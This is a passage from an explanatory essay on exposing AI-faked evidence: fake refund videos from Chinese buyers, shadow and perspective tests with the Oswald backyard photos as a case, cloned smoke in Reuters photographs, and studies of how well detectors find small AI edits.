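A seafood seller in Jiangsu, China, exposed a fake by counting, while Walters's critics needed years and several experts. Li (2025) reports in *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* that a customer bought eight live crabs from the seller, surnamed Gao, on 17 November 2025 and claimed the next day that six had arrived dead. The customer sent photographs and videos, and Gao refunded 195 yuan, about $27.

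When she looked again, she saw that the legs stuck up stiffly and that the flaps on the crabs' undersides lay in ways that didn't fit a natural death. The flaps also show a crab's sex, since they are narrow on males and broad on females. One video showed two males and four females, but another showed three of each.

Gao had packed four males and four females, so the six crabs in either video could have come from her box. But the customer claimed that only six crabs were dead, and both videos were supposed to show them. One video showed one more male and one fewer female than the other, so they could not both be true. Gao could spot this without knowing anything about AI.

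The mismatch did not prove that AI had made the videos, since a dishonest customer could have filmed other people's dead crabs. Gao reported the case to police in Guangzhou on 28 November, and they found that the customer had used a mobile phone to create a synthetic video. They detained the customer for eight days and recovered the money.

The way video generators work may explain the mistake. A typical model builds all the frames of a short clip together, so the crabs at the end tend to match the crabs at the beginning. Two clips made separately share only the user's instructions and any picture the user supplied. An instruction to show six dead crabs fixes their number but not their sexes, and whoever made these videos probably never thought about the flaps.

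Comparing recordings also helped a California court in the Mendones case, where the judge had genuine and fake videos of the same witness.

### Asking for another picture

Gao had two videos because the customer volunteered them. Other Chinese sellers now ask for more evidence because buyers have learned to photograph the fruit they received and use AI to make it look mouldy, as Lu reports in *China consumers use AI to alter product photos*. In NDTV's *Chinese Consumers Use AI To Fake Damaged Goods And Claim Refunds*, a buyer demanded a full refund for a mug covered in spiderweb cracks, then withdrew the claim immediately when the seller asked for a video. Another seller told Chinese reporters that customers who seem suspicious refuse to send a video or a photograph from a different angle, according to Asia Business Daily's *Anyone Can Tell These Photos Are Strange*.

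A withdrawn claim is good evidence of a fake but not proof, because an honest buyer may decide that a cheap mug isn't worth the trouble. Suppose one claim in five is fake, and 80 per cent of fakers withdraw when the seller asks for a video, but only 5 per cent of honest buyers do. Out of 100 claims, 16 fakers and 4 honest buyers withdraw, so a withdrawn claim is fake four times out of five. Of the 80 buyers who send a video, only 4 are fakers. The request is therefore useful even though the seller can't tell a good fake video from a real one, as long as most fakers don't bother to make one.

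Some customers do bother to fake a video, even over a cheap purchase. In Yiwu, a customer complained about loose stitching on a pair of shoes that cost slightly more than 10 yuan, after wearing them for several days. The shop asked the customer to cut up the shoes on camera. According to Li, the customer first sent what looked like an AI-generated clip, and cut up the real shoes only when the shop insisted.

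Asking a buyer to cut up faulty shoes is clever because the seller doesn't have to spot a fake by eye. An honest buyer loses little by destroying them, but a cheat loses the shoes they wanted for free. An AI-generated video defeats this test because the cheat can appear to destroy the shoes while keeping them.

### Fakes that answer the request

In late 2025 China Daily quoted Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, advising sellers to demand longer videos with several specific actions. He said AI still struggled to blend in human features and keep the movement smooth. The advice was sensible then, but it relies on a weakness that developers are working to remove.

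In July 2026, a buyer in Guangdong province claimed that four butterfly koi had died and sent a video. The seller noticed that a "dead" fish closed its eyes, which koi can't do because they have no eyelids. 荔枝新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet, reports in *买家发AI生成死鱼视频要求退款被拒* that the buyer offered to drop the matter if the seller took down his post about it. Because the video contradicted a fact about koi, the seller could expose it without comparing it with another picture.

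The October case is more worrying for sellers. A customer in China paid a shop in Chengdu 585 yuan for several ornamental fish and said that all of them had died. There was no unboxing video, and the customer's clip swept quickly over a single fish. The seller, Mr Wan, still couldn't be sure whether the fish were dead, because they normally lie still and only stiffen when they die. He promised a refund if the customer flushed them down the toilet. The customer replied with an AI-generated video, according to *585元买鱼称全死用AI视频骗退款，商家回应* (荔枝新闻, 2026). Wan had not approved the refund when the story appeared.

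Flushing the fish works on the same principle as cutting up the shoes, since only a cheat has live fish to lose. A year earlier, the demand for a set action made the cheat with the mug give up, but it didn't work here. Flushing was also a poor choice of action because it can't be repeated, so a customer would have had a good excuse for refusing to film it again.

As with the old hoaxes, these cases don't show how often the fakes succeed, because sellers can only complain about the ones they recognise.

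There are also simple ways to avoid the crab mistake. A cheat can generate one long clip in which the camera moves around the object, and pass off stills from it as photographs taken from different angles. Or the cheat can give the image model its own earlier picture and ask for the same object from the left. The model still has to invent whatever the earlier picture didn't show, such as the far side of a crack, but there is not yet another picture of those details to contradict. Contradictions are likely only when two images show the same detail and the model had no access to one of them while making the other.

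Mixing real and fake evidence also helps a buyer who makes a false refund claim. The buyer really has the mug and can show the maker's mark or the order number on request, because only the crack is fake. For the same reason, the seller's own records may not help much. A fruit shop in Jiaxing filmed every parcel before posting it, showing the colour and size of the fruit and the serial number on the packaging. When the owner's daughter submitted these videos with the suspicious photographs, the online platform still rejected her complaint. The videos could not show whether the fruit was still fresh when it arrived.

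### Requests that are still hard to fake

A useful request has to test the damage itself. The seller of the cracked mug could ask the buyer to fill it with water and hold it over a paper towel. The crack would then have to match the earlier photograph, and water would have to leak from it in the right place. A general video of the mug is much less useful, because a model can generate one that starts with the false photograph and moves the camera a little.

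A live video call gives a buyer less time to fake evidence. After receiving the instruction, Wan's customer had time to generate a clip and could discard bad attempts. On a call, the seller can choose each action after seeing the last one, and the buyer has a few seconds to respond. Software can already change a face during a live call, and it may well become able to add a crack to a mug, but keeping the crack in place while somebody turns the mug and pours water into it is much harder. A call also takes up the seller's time, which matters when the goods are worth less than 100 yuan. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes buyers making such claims in bulk for profit, while small shops wait through long platform reviews.

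Asking for more pictures will not catch a buyer who deliberately breaks the mug. The photograph is staged, but the crack is real, so every further picture will be consistent with it. The buyer does lose the mug, which removes most of the point if they wanted to keep it, but not if they only wanted revenge on the shop.

Asking for more pictures also works only if the subject still exists and the person asked feels obliged to cooperate. Walters had investigators' cameras in his house, but he could always say that the craft had not appeared. A newspaper can't get new pictures of an arrest that is over, but it can ask for the frames taken just before and after, which a press photographer will usually have. Someone who altered one picture from the internet would have to generate those frames, but modern tools can make a short video from a single still.

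The neighbouring frames would agree with the altered picture, but a stranger's photograph of the same scene might not. A faker can make new pictures consistent with every image they have seen, including everything already online, but not with a picture that is still on somebody else's phone. An editor who receives a doubtful photograph of a public event therefore has a reason to collect other people's pictures before publishing it, and to keep some of them private until the sender has answered questions about the details.

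## Can shadows and perspective still show that a picture is false?

Gao needed two videos to catch the customer with the dead crabs, but shadows and perspective can show that a single picture is false. In most outdoor photographs, one sun lights everything and one lens records it, so all the shadows and straight edges must fit the same geometry, including those a forger adds. Checking this requires no guesses about wind or size, unlike the wave measurement at Loch Ness. But most people check by eye and often get it wrong. The best-known photographs that viewers have rejected because of their shadows are genuine.

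### The backyard photographs of Lee Harvey Oswald

After the murder of President John F. Kennedy in Dallas in November 1963, police found snapshots of the accused, Lee Harvey Oswald, standing in a backyard with a rifle and two newspapers. Oswald said they were fake, but according to Smithsonian Magazine, his wife had taken them. If he was lying, this was an early attempt to gain the liar's dividend, the benefit a liar gets from calling real evidence fake. Jack Ruby killed him two days after the assassination, so no trial tested the claim.

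The Warren Commission, the official inquiry, accepted the pictures as genuine and worked out when Marina Oswald took them. According to the House Select Committee on Assassinations, which reopened the case in the 1970s, postal authorities said that both newspapers would have reached Dallas by 28 March 1963. Marina remembered taking the pictures on a Sunday about two weeks before Oswald allegedly shot at General Edwin Walker on 10 April. The commission settled on Sunday 31 March.

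Critics thought that someone had put Oswald's face on another man's body. The shadow of his nose falls straight down towards his lip, but his body's shadow stretches to one side on the ground, which seemed impossible in a single photograph lit by one sun. They also thought that his chin was too square and that he was leaning too far to stay upright. The House Select Committee on Assassinations' *Photograph Authentication* records that Malcolm Thompson, a British forensic photography expert working from copies, called the pictures composites in a 1978 BBC documentary, and that an analyst at the Canadian Department of Defense agreed.

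### Marks from the camera

The committee's photographic panel had better material, including the one surviving negative. Its experts first tried to identify the camera that took the pictures. Marina had testified that she used an Imperial Reflex, a simple camera in which the film sits behind a rectangular opening. Any roughness along the edge of the opening leaves the same irregular border on every negative.

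Most prints were cropped and lack that border, but in 1977 the committee's investigators found an uncropped print of one pose, much clearer than the copy already in evidence. Sergeant Cecil Kirk, a member of the panel, testified that this print and the surviving negative of another pose both had edge markings unique to the Imperial Reflex. He also reported that all the prints had scratches made by the same camera as the film wound through it.

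Griffith disputes this in *The HSCA and Fraud in the Backyard Rifle Photos*, and says that a forger had three ways to put the edge marks on the film. He is right that the marks can't settle the matter alone. They show which camera exposed the film, but a forger with access to that camera could have used it to photograph a pasted-up composite.

In the House Select Committee on Assassinations' *Testimony of Calvin S. McCamy and Sgt. Cecil W. Kirk (Resumed)*, McCamy explains that the panel tied the pictures to Oswald's camera and then checked whether they were fakes. It examined the negative and the best prints for signs of pasting or retouching and found none. A forger would also have had to fake three poses well, each with its own shadows.

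### Farid's models of the head and the body

Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, examined the nose and body shadows in 2009. Live Science's *Incriminating Photo of Lee Harvey Oswald Not Faked* describes how he built a 3D model of Oswald's head and part of the backyard, lit it with a single sun, and found that this one light could explain every shadow in the photograph. The direction of a shadow in a picture depends on the surface it falls on as well as on the light. The nose's shadow falls on a steep, curved face and the body's shadow falls on the ground, so there is no reason to expect the two to point the same way.

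Farid (2010) gave a fuller version of this analysis in *A 3-D Photo Forensic Analysis of the Lee Harvey Oswald Backyard Photo*. In 2015 his group examined Oswald's posture. A standing person is balanced if a vertical line through their centre of mass falls within the area covered by their feet. A photograph doesn't show how far each part of the body is from the camera, so viewers can't see where that line falls. The group posed a realistic 3D body to match the picture and found that Oswald would have been stable, although he looks off balance.

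The maker of a 3D model chooses the position of the sun and the depth of each limb, so a good fit shows only that one sun and a real man could have produced the picture. That was enough to answer the critics, who had said this was impossible. To argue that the picture was genuine, Farid had to add that it was "highly improbable" that anyone could have made such a perfect forgery in 1963. That was a reasonable claim about 1963, but it depends on what forgers can do, which has changed.

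### The shadow test

Farid's models took a lot of work, but a simpler test needs only the picture and a ruler. Light travels in straight lines, so the light source, a point on an object and the shadow of that point lie on one line. An ordinary lens keeps straight lines straight, so a line drawn in the picture from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object must pass through the image of the light source.

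Suppose an examiner measures a picture in pixels, with height counted upwards, and marks three pairs of points:

| Point on the object | Its shadow | Where the line reaches height 400 |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 200) | (150, 100) | (0, 400) |
| (300, 200) | (450, 100) | (0, 400) |
| (500, 200) | (550, 100) | (400, 400) |

The first line moves 50 pixels left for every 100 it climbs, and the second moves 150 left. They meet at (0, 400), so the light must be there. The third object's line has the same slope as the first, but at height 400 it passes 400 pixels to the right of the light. It breaks the rule that every line must pass through the light, so the third object was inserted. Its shadow should have been at (750, 100).

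The false shadow looks right because it is exactly parallel to the first one. The correct shadow would have stretched five times as far sideways and would probably have looked wrong. Someone who pastes in an object and copies the slant of a nearby shadow will make this mistake, and a viewer who expects shadows to run parallel will accept it.

Any two lines meet somewhere unless they are parallel, so the examiner needs at least three pairs of points. Even three pairs can't always show which object is fake. Here the first and third lines could both be correct, and the second object fake, if the sun stood directly to one side. A fourth pair, or a view of the light itself, would show which object is fake.

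The method works for the sun as well as for a lamp. The sun is so far away that its rays are practically parallel, but the lines still meet at its image, which may lie outside the frame. If the sun is behind the photographer, the lines meet where the camera's own shadow would fall. The method works on any surface the shadow lands on, even if it isn't flat.

The test assumes one distant light or one small lamp. Two street lights cast two sets of shadows, and an overcast sky or a large window casts soft shadows with no edge to mark. The examiner also has to find matching points, such as the tip of a post and the tip of its shadow. On a coat or a bush, an examiner can't tell which fold or leaf cast which part of the shadow. *When 2D Cues Fail* (2026), which is about finding altered regions with 3D reconstruction, describes the older physical methods as easy to interpret and effective when their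 assumptions hold, but less reliable on degraded pictures.

### Vanishing points

Straight edges follow a similar rule. Parallel lines, such as the rails of a railway track, appear to meet at one vanishing point in a photograph. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) presents a tool that uses this rule to repair generated pictures of buildings.

Suppose a photograph shows a view down a street. The kerb runs from (0, 0) through (200, 100), and the top of a long wall runs from (0, 600) through (200, 500). If the street is level, both edges are parallel in reality, and in the picture they meet at (600, 300). Somebody has added a sign fixed flat to the wall, and its lower edge starts at (100, 400). That edge should also head for (600, 300), so its height should be 380 at x = 200. If the forger drew it level, it is only 20 pixels too high there, which is easy to miss, but if the line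 is extended to the meeting point, it is 100 pixels too high.

The examiner again has to know something about the scene. A sign that sticks out from the wall and faces the camera may have a level edge. Old buildings also lean, and a wide-angle lens bends straight lines near the edge of the frame unless software corrects it.

Both tests hold up better than methods that rely on traces in the pixels when a picture is copied or compressed. If someone prints a picture and photographs the flat print, straight lines stay straight and lines that met at a point still meet at one, so rephotographing would not hide a false shadow. The same is true of shrinking, screenshots and heavy compression, as long as the examiner can still see the edges. A staged photograph can pass both tests, however, because real props, such as the cardboard fairies at Cottingley, obey the laws of optics.

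### Why judging by eye misleads

The Oswald critics saw errors that weren't there, but people more often overlook real ones. *Humans Are Easily Fooled by Digital Images* (2015) cites work by Farid and others in which people were bad at noticing false shadows, reflections and perspective. *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier experiments in which people began to notice that one object was lit differently from the rest only when its light was off by roughly 30 to 40 degrees.

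People do better when the error is large. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) mirrored one object and its shadow in real photographs, leaving the background unchanged. This typically rotated the shadow by about 150 degrees. Shown the correct and mirrored versions side by side, three students chose the correct one 91 per cent of the time. Three students are a small sample, and a reader on social media doesn't have the correct version for comparison.

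Training may help a little. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a half-hour course that taught government analysts to look for inconsistent lighting, shadows, reflections and perspective. The course also covered bad hands, garbled lettering, plastic-looking skin and several other faults, so the analysts' improvement can't be credited to the lessons on shadows and perspective alone.

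Morita and colleagues showed 21 AI models one picture at a time and asked whether the shadow fitted the scene. Every model scored between 49.7 and 52.7 per cent, where guessing gives 50, and most gave the same answer almost every time. On the side-by-side test, GPT-5 scored 54 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63. These tests date from June 2026 and newer models may do better, but an examiner would still be wiser to draw the lines than to ask a chatbot.

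The researchers did get better results by having an image editor draw the shadow that the scene seemed to need, and then asking the chatbot which of the two pictures matched it. The average score of the open models rose from 51 to 74 per cent, and the best of them reached 90. An investigator could use the same method on a doubtful shadow, but if the hoaxer had used the same editor, the shadow it drew for the investigator would have the same mistakes as the fake.

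### How well current generators obey the rules

In 2022 geometry looked like a promising way to detect AI pictures. *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) was a first study of the lighting in pictures made by OpenAI's DALL·E 2. *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) found that the buildings and shadows in DALL·E 2's pictures were usually consistent within any small area but not across the whole picture. It warned that larger models might eventually learn the rules of perspective. Okumura and colleagues still found mismatched vanishing points in pictures from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney v6.1, but those generators are now old.

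For hybrid evidence, it is more useful to know how well an AI editor fits something new into a real photograph. Morita and colleagues removed an object's shadow from 458 real scenes and used four AI editors to put one back, without specifying where it should fall. The new shadow fell in the right direction, out of left, right or towards the viewer, between 61 and 80 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and the open model FLUX.1 Kontext did best, at 79 and 80 per cent. A language model classified the directions, and three people who checked the FLUX pictures themselves thought 86 per cent were right.

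These figures overstate the editors' accuracy, because a shadow can fall on the correct side and still be far from the correct line. Giroux and colleagues measured the error in degrees. They had 16 models add grey spheres to photographs from about a thousand indoor scenes where the direction of the light was known, then used the shading on each sphere to work out where the model had put the light. The median error ranged from 11 degrees for FLUX.1 Fill, released in November 2024, to 35 degrees for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Neither newer nor larger models were more accurate.

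Nearly everyone would miss an error of 11 degrees, but it can often be measured. If the whole error were sideways, it would move the tip of a 1.8-metre shadow by about 35 centimetres. But the study measured the shading on the spheres, not the shadows they cast, and did not cover sunlight.

Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, made a more demanding comparison. They took about a thousand pairs of photographs, each showing the same room with a lamp on and off. They then asked six AI editors to switch the lamp on or off in one picture and compared the result with the real photograph, allowing for differences in exposure and lamp brightness. The best editor, Google's Nano Banana Pro, came remarkably close. The errors were larger in areas that got less of the lamp's light. In one odd case, Nano Banana 2 treated a dove in flight as a solid object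 near the lamp and gave it a shadow on the wall. In another, Flux 2 Max turned off a lamp but left the staircase shadows it had cast.

In *PICABench*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) report worse results. The best editors passed only 63 per cent of the questions about how light and shadow fall. GPT-5 answered these questions by looking at marked parts of each edited picture, and Küchler and colleagues doubt that this works. When they showed two AI judges a real photograph beside Flux 2 Max's version, the judges chose the real one only 25 and 28 per cent of the time. GPT Image 1.5 led most of Pu and colleagues' categories but came last when compared with real photographs. Pu and colleagues did check that their scores agreed with people's preferences, but people are poor judges of shadows too, so the comparison with real photographs is better evidence.

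AI image editors have improved more at perspective than at lighting. In *The Camera Inside the Editor*, Rückerl (2026) asked editors to cover the floor in a picture with a chequerboard, because its lines reveal the camera position and lens that the painted part implies. In 120 computer-rendered views of three scenes, the lines painted by Qwen-Image-Edit typically pointed to within 0.26 degrees of their vanishing points. Checking such a floor on its own with a ruler would reveal no error.

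The painted floor can still disagree with the photograph around it. Qwen tended toward the perspective of a nearly level camera with a moderately wide lens of about 30 mm. If a photographer tilted the camera by ten degrees, Qwen typically painted the floor for a tilt of about seven. In one scene with an 85 mm lens, which makes parallel lines converge more slowly, it painted a floor suited to a 64 mm lens. Two other editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and LongCat-Image-Edit, made much larger errors. These errors were worse on real photographs than on rendered ones.

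An inserted object is most likely to have the wrong perspective in a photograph with a clear tilt or a long lens. Its lighting is most likely to be wrong when the light comes from above and behind it. In Giroux and colleagues' test, the median error was about 42 degrees in that case, compared with about 12 when the light came from the front. Examiners therefore have a much better chance of detecting an insertion in a press photograph taken from a distance with a long lens, late in the day and into the sun, than in a phone picture taken at eye level at noon.

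### Fixing the geometry

Forgers can also repair these faults. Okumura and colleagues made a tool for improving architectural pictures that would work just as well for a hoaxer. The user draws the correct outlines of a building over the bad ones, and the software repaints only the strip between them.

Developers can also train a model to follow the rules. *iADD* (2026) trained a generator with a reward for lines that meet at a vanishing point, and its pictures improved on that measure without getting worse overall. This is a problem for detection, because developers can train a model to pass any check that a computer can score.

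In *PhysInsert*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image editor specifically to insert objects. For training, they rendered nearly 13,000 pairs of scenes, identical except that one scene in each pair contained an extra object with its shadows and reflections. The editor placed objects more accurately than GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro did, and at distances from the camera closer to the correct ones. But when GPT-5.5 rated the pictures' physical plausibility, the editor scored 3.52 and Nano Banana Pro 3.48, a difference within the margin of error.

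Passing a shadow check now means much less than it did for Farid, but failing one is still strong evidence of forgery. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. If a forger in 1963 had one chance in fifty of getting every shadow right, a genuine photograph was about fifty times as likely to pass as a forged one. If an editor today gets the shadow right four times in five, a genuine photograph is only about 1.25 times as likely to pass as an edited one. The other edited pictures, one in five, fail. If careful examiners wrongly fail one genuine photograph in a hundred, an edited picture is twenty times as likely to fail as a genuine one.

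### When only a small part is false

In hybrid evidence, the street and lamp posts in the real part of the photograph have correct vanishing points and shadows because the camera recorded a real scene. An examiner who checks fifty lines in the background and finds them all correct has learned nothing about the insertion. Only lines on the suspicious part can be wrong, and the background shows where those lines should go.

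Many generated elements have no lines that these tests can use. The tears on Nekima Levy Armstrong's face have no straight edges and cast no measurable shadow. The rubble in the false picture of Carlisle Bridge is more promising, but loose stones have no parallel edges, and their shadows are too jumbled for anyone to match a corner to its shadow. A crack in a mug cannot be tested this way either. A wolf at a road junction can reasonably be tested if the sun is out, because a walking animal casts a long shadow with recognisable legs.

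Small objects are also harder to test, because errors in marking the points grow as the examiner extends the line toward the light. In the worked example, the objects stood 100 pixels above their shadows. If the examiner misplaced each point by 5 pixels sideways, the line would miss the light by at most 25 pixels, far less than the 400 that exposed the fake. If the inserted object were instead a stone rising only 10 pixels above the end of its shadow, the examiner would have to extend a 10-pixel line by 29 times its own length to reach the light. The same 5-pixel errors could then throw the line off by 295 pixels, so almost any shadow would pass.

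Shadows can help expose a swapped face, even though the edit is small. Critics suspected a face swap in Oswald's case, and Farid's approach suits this kind of edit well. An examiner can build a 3D model of the person's head from other pictures, find the light that produces the shadows under the nose and chin, and check whether the same light could produce the shadows in the rest of the scene. A face redrawn to match its surroundings may pass this test, but one that is simply pasted in often won't.

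When something has been removed from a photograph, there is no inserted object to test, but the removal may leave other evidence. Someone who erases a man from a street also has to erase his shadow and any reflection in a shop window. A shadow without a visible source is suspicious but isn't proof, because whoever cast it may have been standing just outside the frame. The next step is to ask for the uncropped photograph.

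## Can software find the generated part of a real photograph?

Geometric tests don't work on smoke, because it has no straight edges and nobody can match its shadow to it point by point. Bloggers still exposed a doctored photograph of smoke in about a day in August 2006, because parts of it repeated. Software can search for repeated patches automatically, and it can detect traces too faint for anyone to see. But AI-generated patches seldom repeat anything, and detectors do badly on the small edits that hybrid evidence often involves.

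### Adnan Hajj's smoke

On 5 August 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah, Reuters published a photograph of smoke rising over Beirut after an Israeli air strike. The strike was real, but the photographer, a Lebanese freelancer named Adnan Hajj, had added smoke with Photoshop's cloning tool, which copies pixels from one part of a picture to another. According to a Columbia Journalism Review commentary, *Reuters Takes a Hit in the War on the MSM* (2006), this made the devastation look twice as bad as it was.

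Charles Johnson, who ran the blog Little Green Footballs, wrote about it the same day. "Smoke simply does not contain repeating symmetrical patterns like this," he said. A Reuters photographer in Canada read the post and alerted his editors, according to Pinsent Masons' *Reuters reacts to doctored photos*. By Sunday the agency had dropped Hajj, and on Monday it withdrew all 920 of his pictures. Johnson could expose the edit from the photograph alone because the copy and its source were in the same frame, whereas Randi had needed a children's book to expose the Cottingley fairies.

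Hajj said he was trying to remove dust marks and made mistakes in bad light. Photographers do cover specks of dust by cloning clean sky over them, but as CJR noted, the copying went far beyond specks. Another of his pictures, which showed an Israeli F-16 dropping three flares, was even harder to explain as cleaning. Reuters (2007) reported that technical analysis had found only one real flare and two clones. Hajj denied altering that picture too.

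Senior staff then reviewed thousands of Reuters images from the war, and the editor-in-chief said he was satisfied that no others had been altered. The review is reassuring about clumsy cloning, but less so about neater edits, which the same staff could have missed. The agency also began talking to the photography and software industries about technical ways to detect digital fraud.

### What a copied patch leaves behind

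A program can find cloning like Hajj's by cutting the picture into small overlapping squares and comparing each one with all the others. Two similar squares prove little, since one bit of plain sky looks much like another. But if several hundred squares each have a twin exactly 140 pixels to the right, somebody has almost certainly copied a region. The main false alarms come from things that really repeat, such as the windows of an apartment block.

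Sensor noise can reveal an inserted patch even when nothing in the picture repeats. No two pixels on a camera's sensor respond to light in the same way, so every photograph from that camera contains the same faint pattern of slightly brighter and darker points. An examiner can estimate the pattern from other photographs taken with the camera, then look for it in each part of the doubtful one. The film-edge marks in the Oswald case also identified a camera, but sensor noise covers the whole picture, so an area where the pattern is missing can show where the picture was altered. The method can also reveal cloned smoke, because copying the smoke moves the camera's pattern to the wrong position.

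Compression also leaves traces. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides a picture into squares of eight by eight pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each. If someone copies a patch and pastes it elsewhere in the picture, its old squares line up with those around it only when the patch has moved an exact multiple of eight pixels both across and down, which happens by chance one time in 64. A patch from another file may also have been saved more or fewer times than its surroundings.

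An AI-generated patch has no matching area elsewhere in the photograph, because the model made it from random noise. It also lacks sensor noise and traces of earlier saves, so an examiner can still detect it by comparing it with its surroundings. Unlike cloned smoke, it has a regular pattern in its fine detail, which the generator's decoder leaves when it turns a compressed grid of numbers into pixels. The table shows what an examiner could hope to find in each kind of fake before anyone shrinks, compresses or rephotographs it.

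| Trace | Cloned patch | Generated patch in an untouched photograph | Whole-image regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated areas | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Sensor noise | In the wrong position | Missing from the patch | Damaged everywhere |
| Earlier compression | Squares out of line | Missing from the patch | Lost everywhere |
| Generator's pattern | None | In the patch only | Everywhere |

### Local edits and whole-image regeneration

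Localization tools depend on a contrast between the edited patch and its surroundings, and regenerating the whole image removes that contrast. Detectors that give the whole picture one score have trouble with local edits, which leave the generator's pattern in only one small area. *DailyBench* (2026), a collection of test images, describes locally edited pictures as harder to detect partly for this reason.

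The pattern a generator leaves can be specific to its exact decoder. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tests a picture by passing it through a decoder. If that decoder made the picture, it hardly changes, because it is already the kind of picture the decoder produces, while a camera photograph changes more. With the exact decoder of each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, the test caught between 94 and 100 per cent of that version's pictures while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of real ones. With a nearly identical decoder, it caught between 7 and 42 per cent.

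Pandey tested fully generated pictures, but whole-image regeneration ends with the same kind of decoding, so the test should work there too. However, the examiner has to guess the right decoder, because companies don't publish the decoders of their commercial editors. The trace is also fragile. In a version of the detector that Pandey trained, shrinking a picture once and resaving it, or blurring it slightly, lowered the detection rate by 19 to 27 percentage points.

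### What the detectors were really detecting

In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) checked whether detectors respond to the generated part of an edited photograph. Their test, Inpainting Exchange, used 30,000 photographs and two edited versions of each, both containing the same generated patch. The decoder had also redrawn the rest of the photograph in the first version, while the rest of the second matched the original pixel for pixel. Most detectors did far worse on the second version, although a detector that recognises generated content should do about equally well on both.

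| Detector | Accuracy when the surroundings were redrawn | Accuracy when the surroundings were original |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94% | 55% |
| DDA | 98% | 58% |
| B-Free | 97% | 81% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91% | 55% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 93% | 56% |

Half the pictures in each comparison were genuine, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Most of the success that makes B-Free look like an exception came from large edits. Its accuracy fell to 56 per cent when the patch covered a fifth of the picture or less, as it did in three-quarters of the edited pictures.

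Control tests make this explanation convincing. Corvi2023 flagged 1 per cent of untouched photographs, but 91 per cent of photographs that had gone through the decoder with no other change. When the researchers put the real content back into the edited area but kept the redrawn surroundings, it still flagged 88 per cent. When they kept the generated patch but restored the original surroundings, it flagged 11 per cent. The detector had learned to recognise the decoder's effect on the background, and the generated patch made almost no difference.

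Such a detector can therefore pass a photograph with a generated person in it, as well as flag genuine photographs that someone has merely cleaned up with AI. Missed edits are hard to notice because, like undiscovered hoaxes, they leave no record. Hive Moderation's recall fell from 83 to 10 per cent on the local edits, yet 94 per cent of the pictures it flagged had been edited. Anyone who checked only the flagged pictures would have concluded that the service worked well.

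The edits came from older models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the researchers couldn't test closed commercial editors that redraw the whole picture. Detectors may do better on those because the decoder affects every part of the image. Retraining helps somewhat with local edits, which leave the surroundings original. A detector trained on both local edits and edits with redrawn surroundings was 69 per cent accurate on the first and 89 per cent on the second. Its accuracy on local edits fell to 59 per cent when they came from a model not used in its training.

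Other recent detectors do better, mainly on large edits. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors only on fully generated pictures and tested them on edited photographs. On the BR-Gen collection, older methods scored between 0.47 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a detector built on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, scored 0.86. But for four of the five editing models in BR-Gen, the edited area covered 56 per cent of the picture on average. For Adobe Firefly and the Flux models, in the paper's other collections, it averaged 5.5 per cent. The BR-Gen scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these detectors would handle a small edit, such as tears added to a face.

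### Marking the altered part

An examiner usually wants more than a score for the whole picture. If a tool marks the part somebody changed, people can check whether that part matters to the claim.

*LocateEdit-Bench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether software can find the parts of a photograph changed by recent AI editors. Wu and colleagues collected 231,000 photographs edited by four open models, which redraw a picture to follow a typed instruction. The instructions added an object, swapped one object for another, or changed an object's appearance. They trained eight tools to locate the edits in these pictures and tested them on 24,000 others.

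They scored the tools partly by overlap, which is the area covered by both the tool's marking and the correct answer, divided by the area covered by either. Suppose an edit covers 1,000 pixels and the tool marks 1,000 pixels, 800 of them correctly. Together the two areas cover 1,200 pixels, so the overlap is 800/1,200, or 67 per cent. The best tool, SegFormer, averaged 77 per cent, which is good enough to point an examiner to the right object.

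The researchers also reported that SegFormer labelled 96 per cent of pixels correctly, but this is a very poor measure of how well it finds edits. If an edit covers a tenth of the picture, a tool that marks nothing still gets 90 per cent of the pixels right.

SegFormer, which was built to outline objects in ordinary photographs, beat tools designed to find tampering. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding these edits requires understanding what is in the picture as well as detecting faint traces. The pixels that one editor had changed were also duller and darker, on average, than the background. So although regeneration destroys the older traces, as Mareen and colleagues found, a tool can learn new ones if it has plenty of examples from the same editor.

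When Wu and colleagues trained the tools on one editor's pictures and tested them on another's, all of them did substantially worse. Moderate JPEG compression cut SegFormer's overlap from 77 to 72 per cent, and a slight blur lowered it about as much. The blur reduced the overlap of PSCC-Net, a forensic tool, much more, from 62 to 43 per cent.

The test has two other limits that matter for evidence. All 24,000 test pictures were edited, so the scores don't show how often a tool would mark part of an untouched photograph. The correct answers came from a program that outlined the object named in the instruction, so they leave out changes that nobody requested, such as those that Qwen-Image-Edit, one of the four editors, is known to make elsewhere in a picture. If an AI editor darkened Nekima Levy Armstrong's skin while adding tears, a tool could score perfectly on this test without marking the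 darkening.

Training on each new editor takes a lot of work, so some researchers are trying to avoid it. *Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer* (2026) describes a method that disturbs a picture slightly and measures how much a general vision model's description of each small patch shifts. These shifts are enough to locate edits, though how well the method works depends on how it disturbs the picture. Others are collecting better training material. In *Impostor*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 100,000 local edits from seven recent models.

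### Exhibits like those in a real dispute

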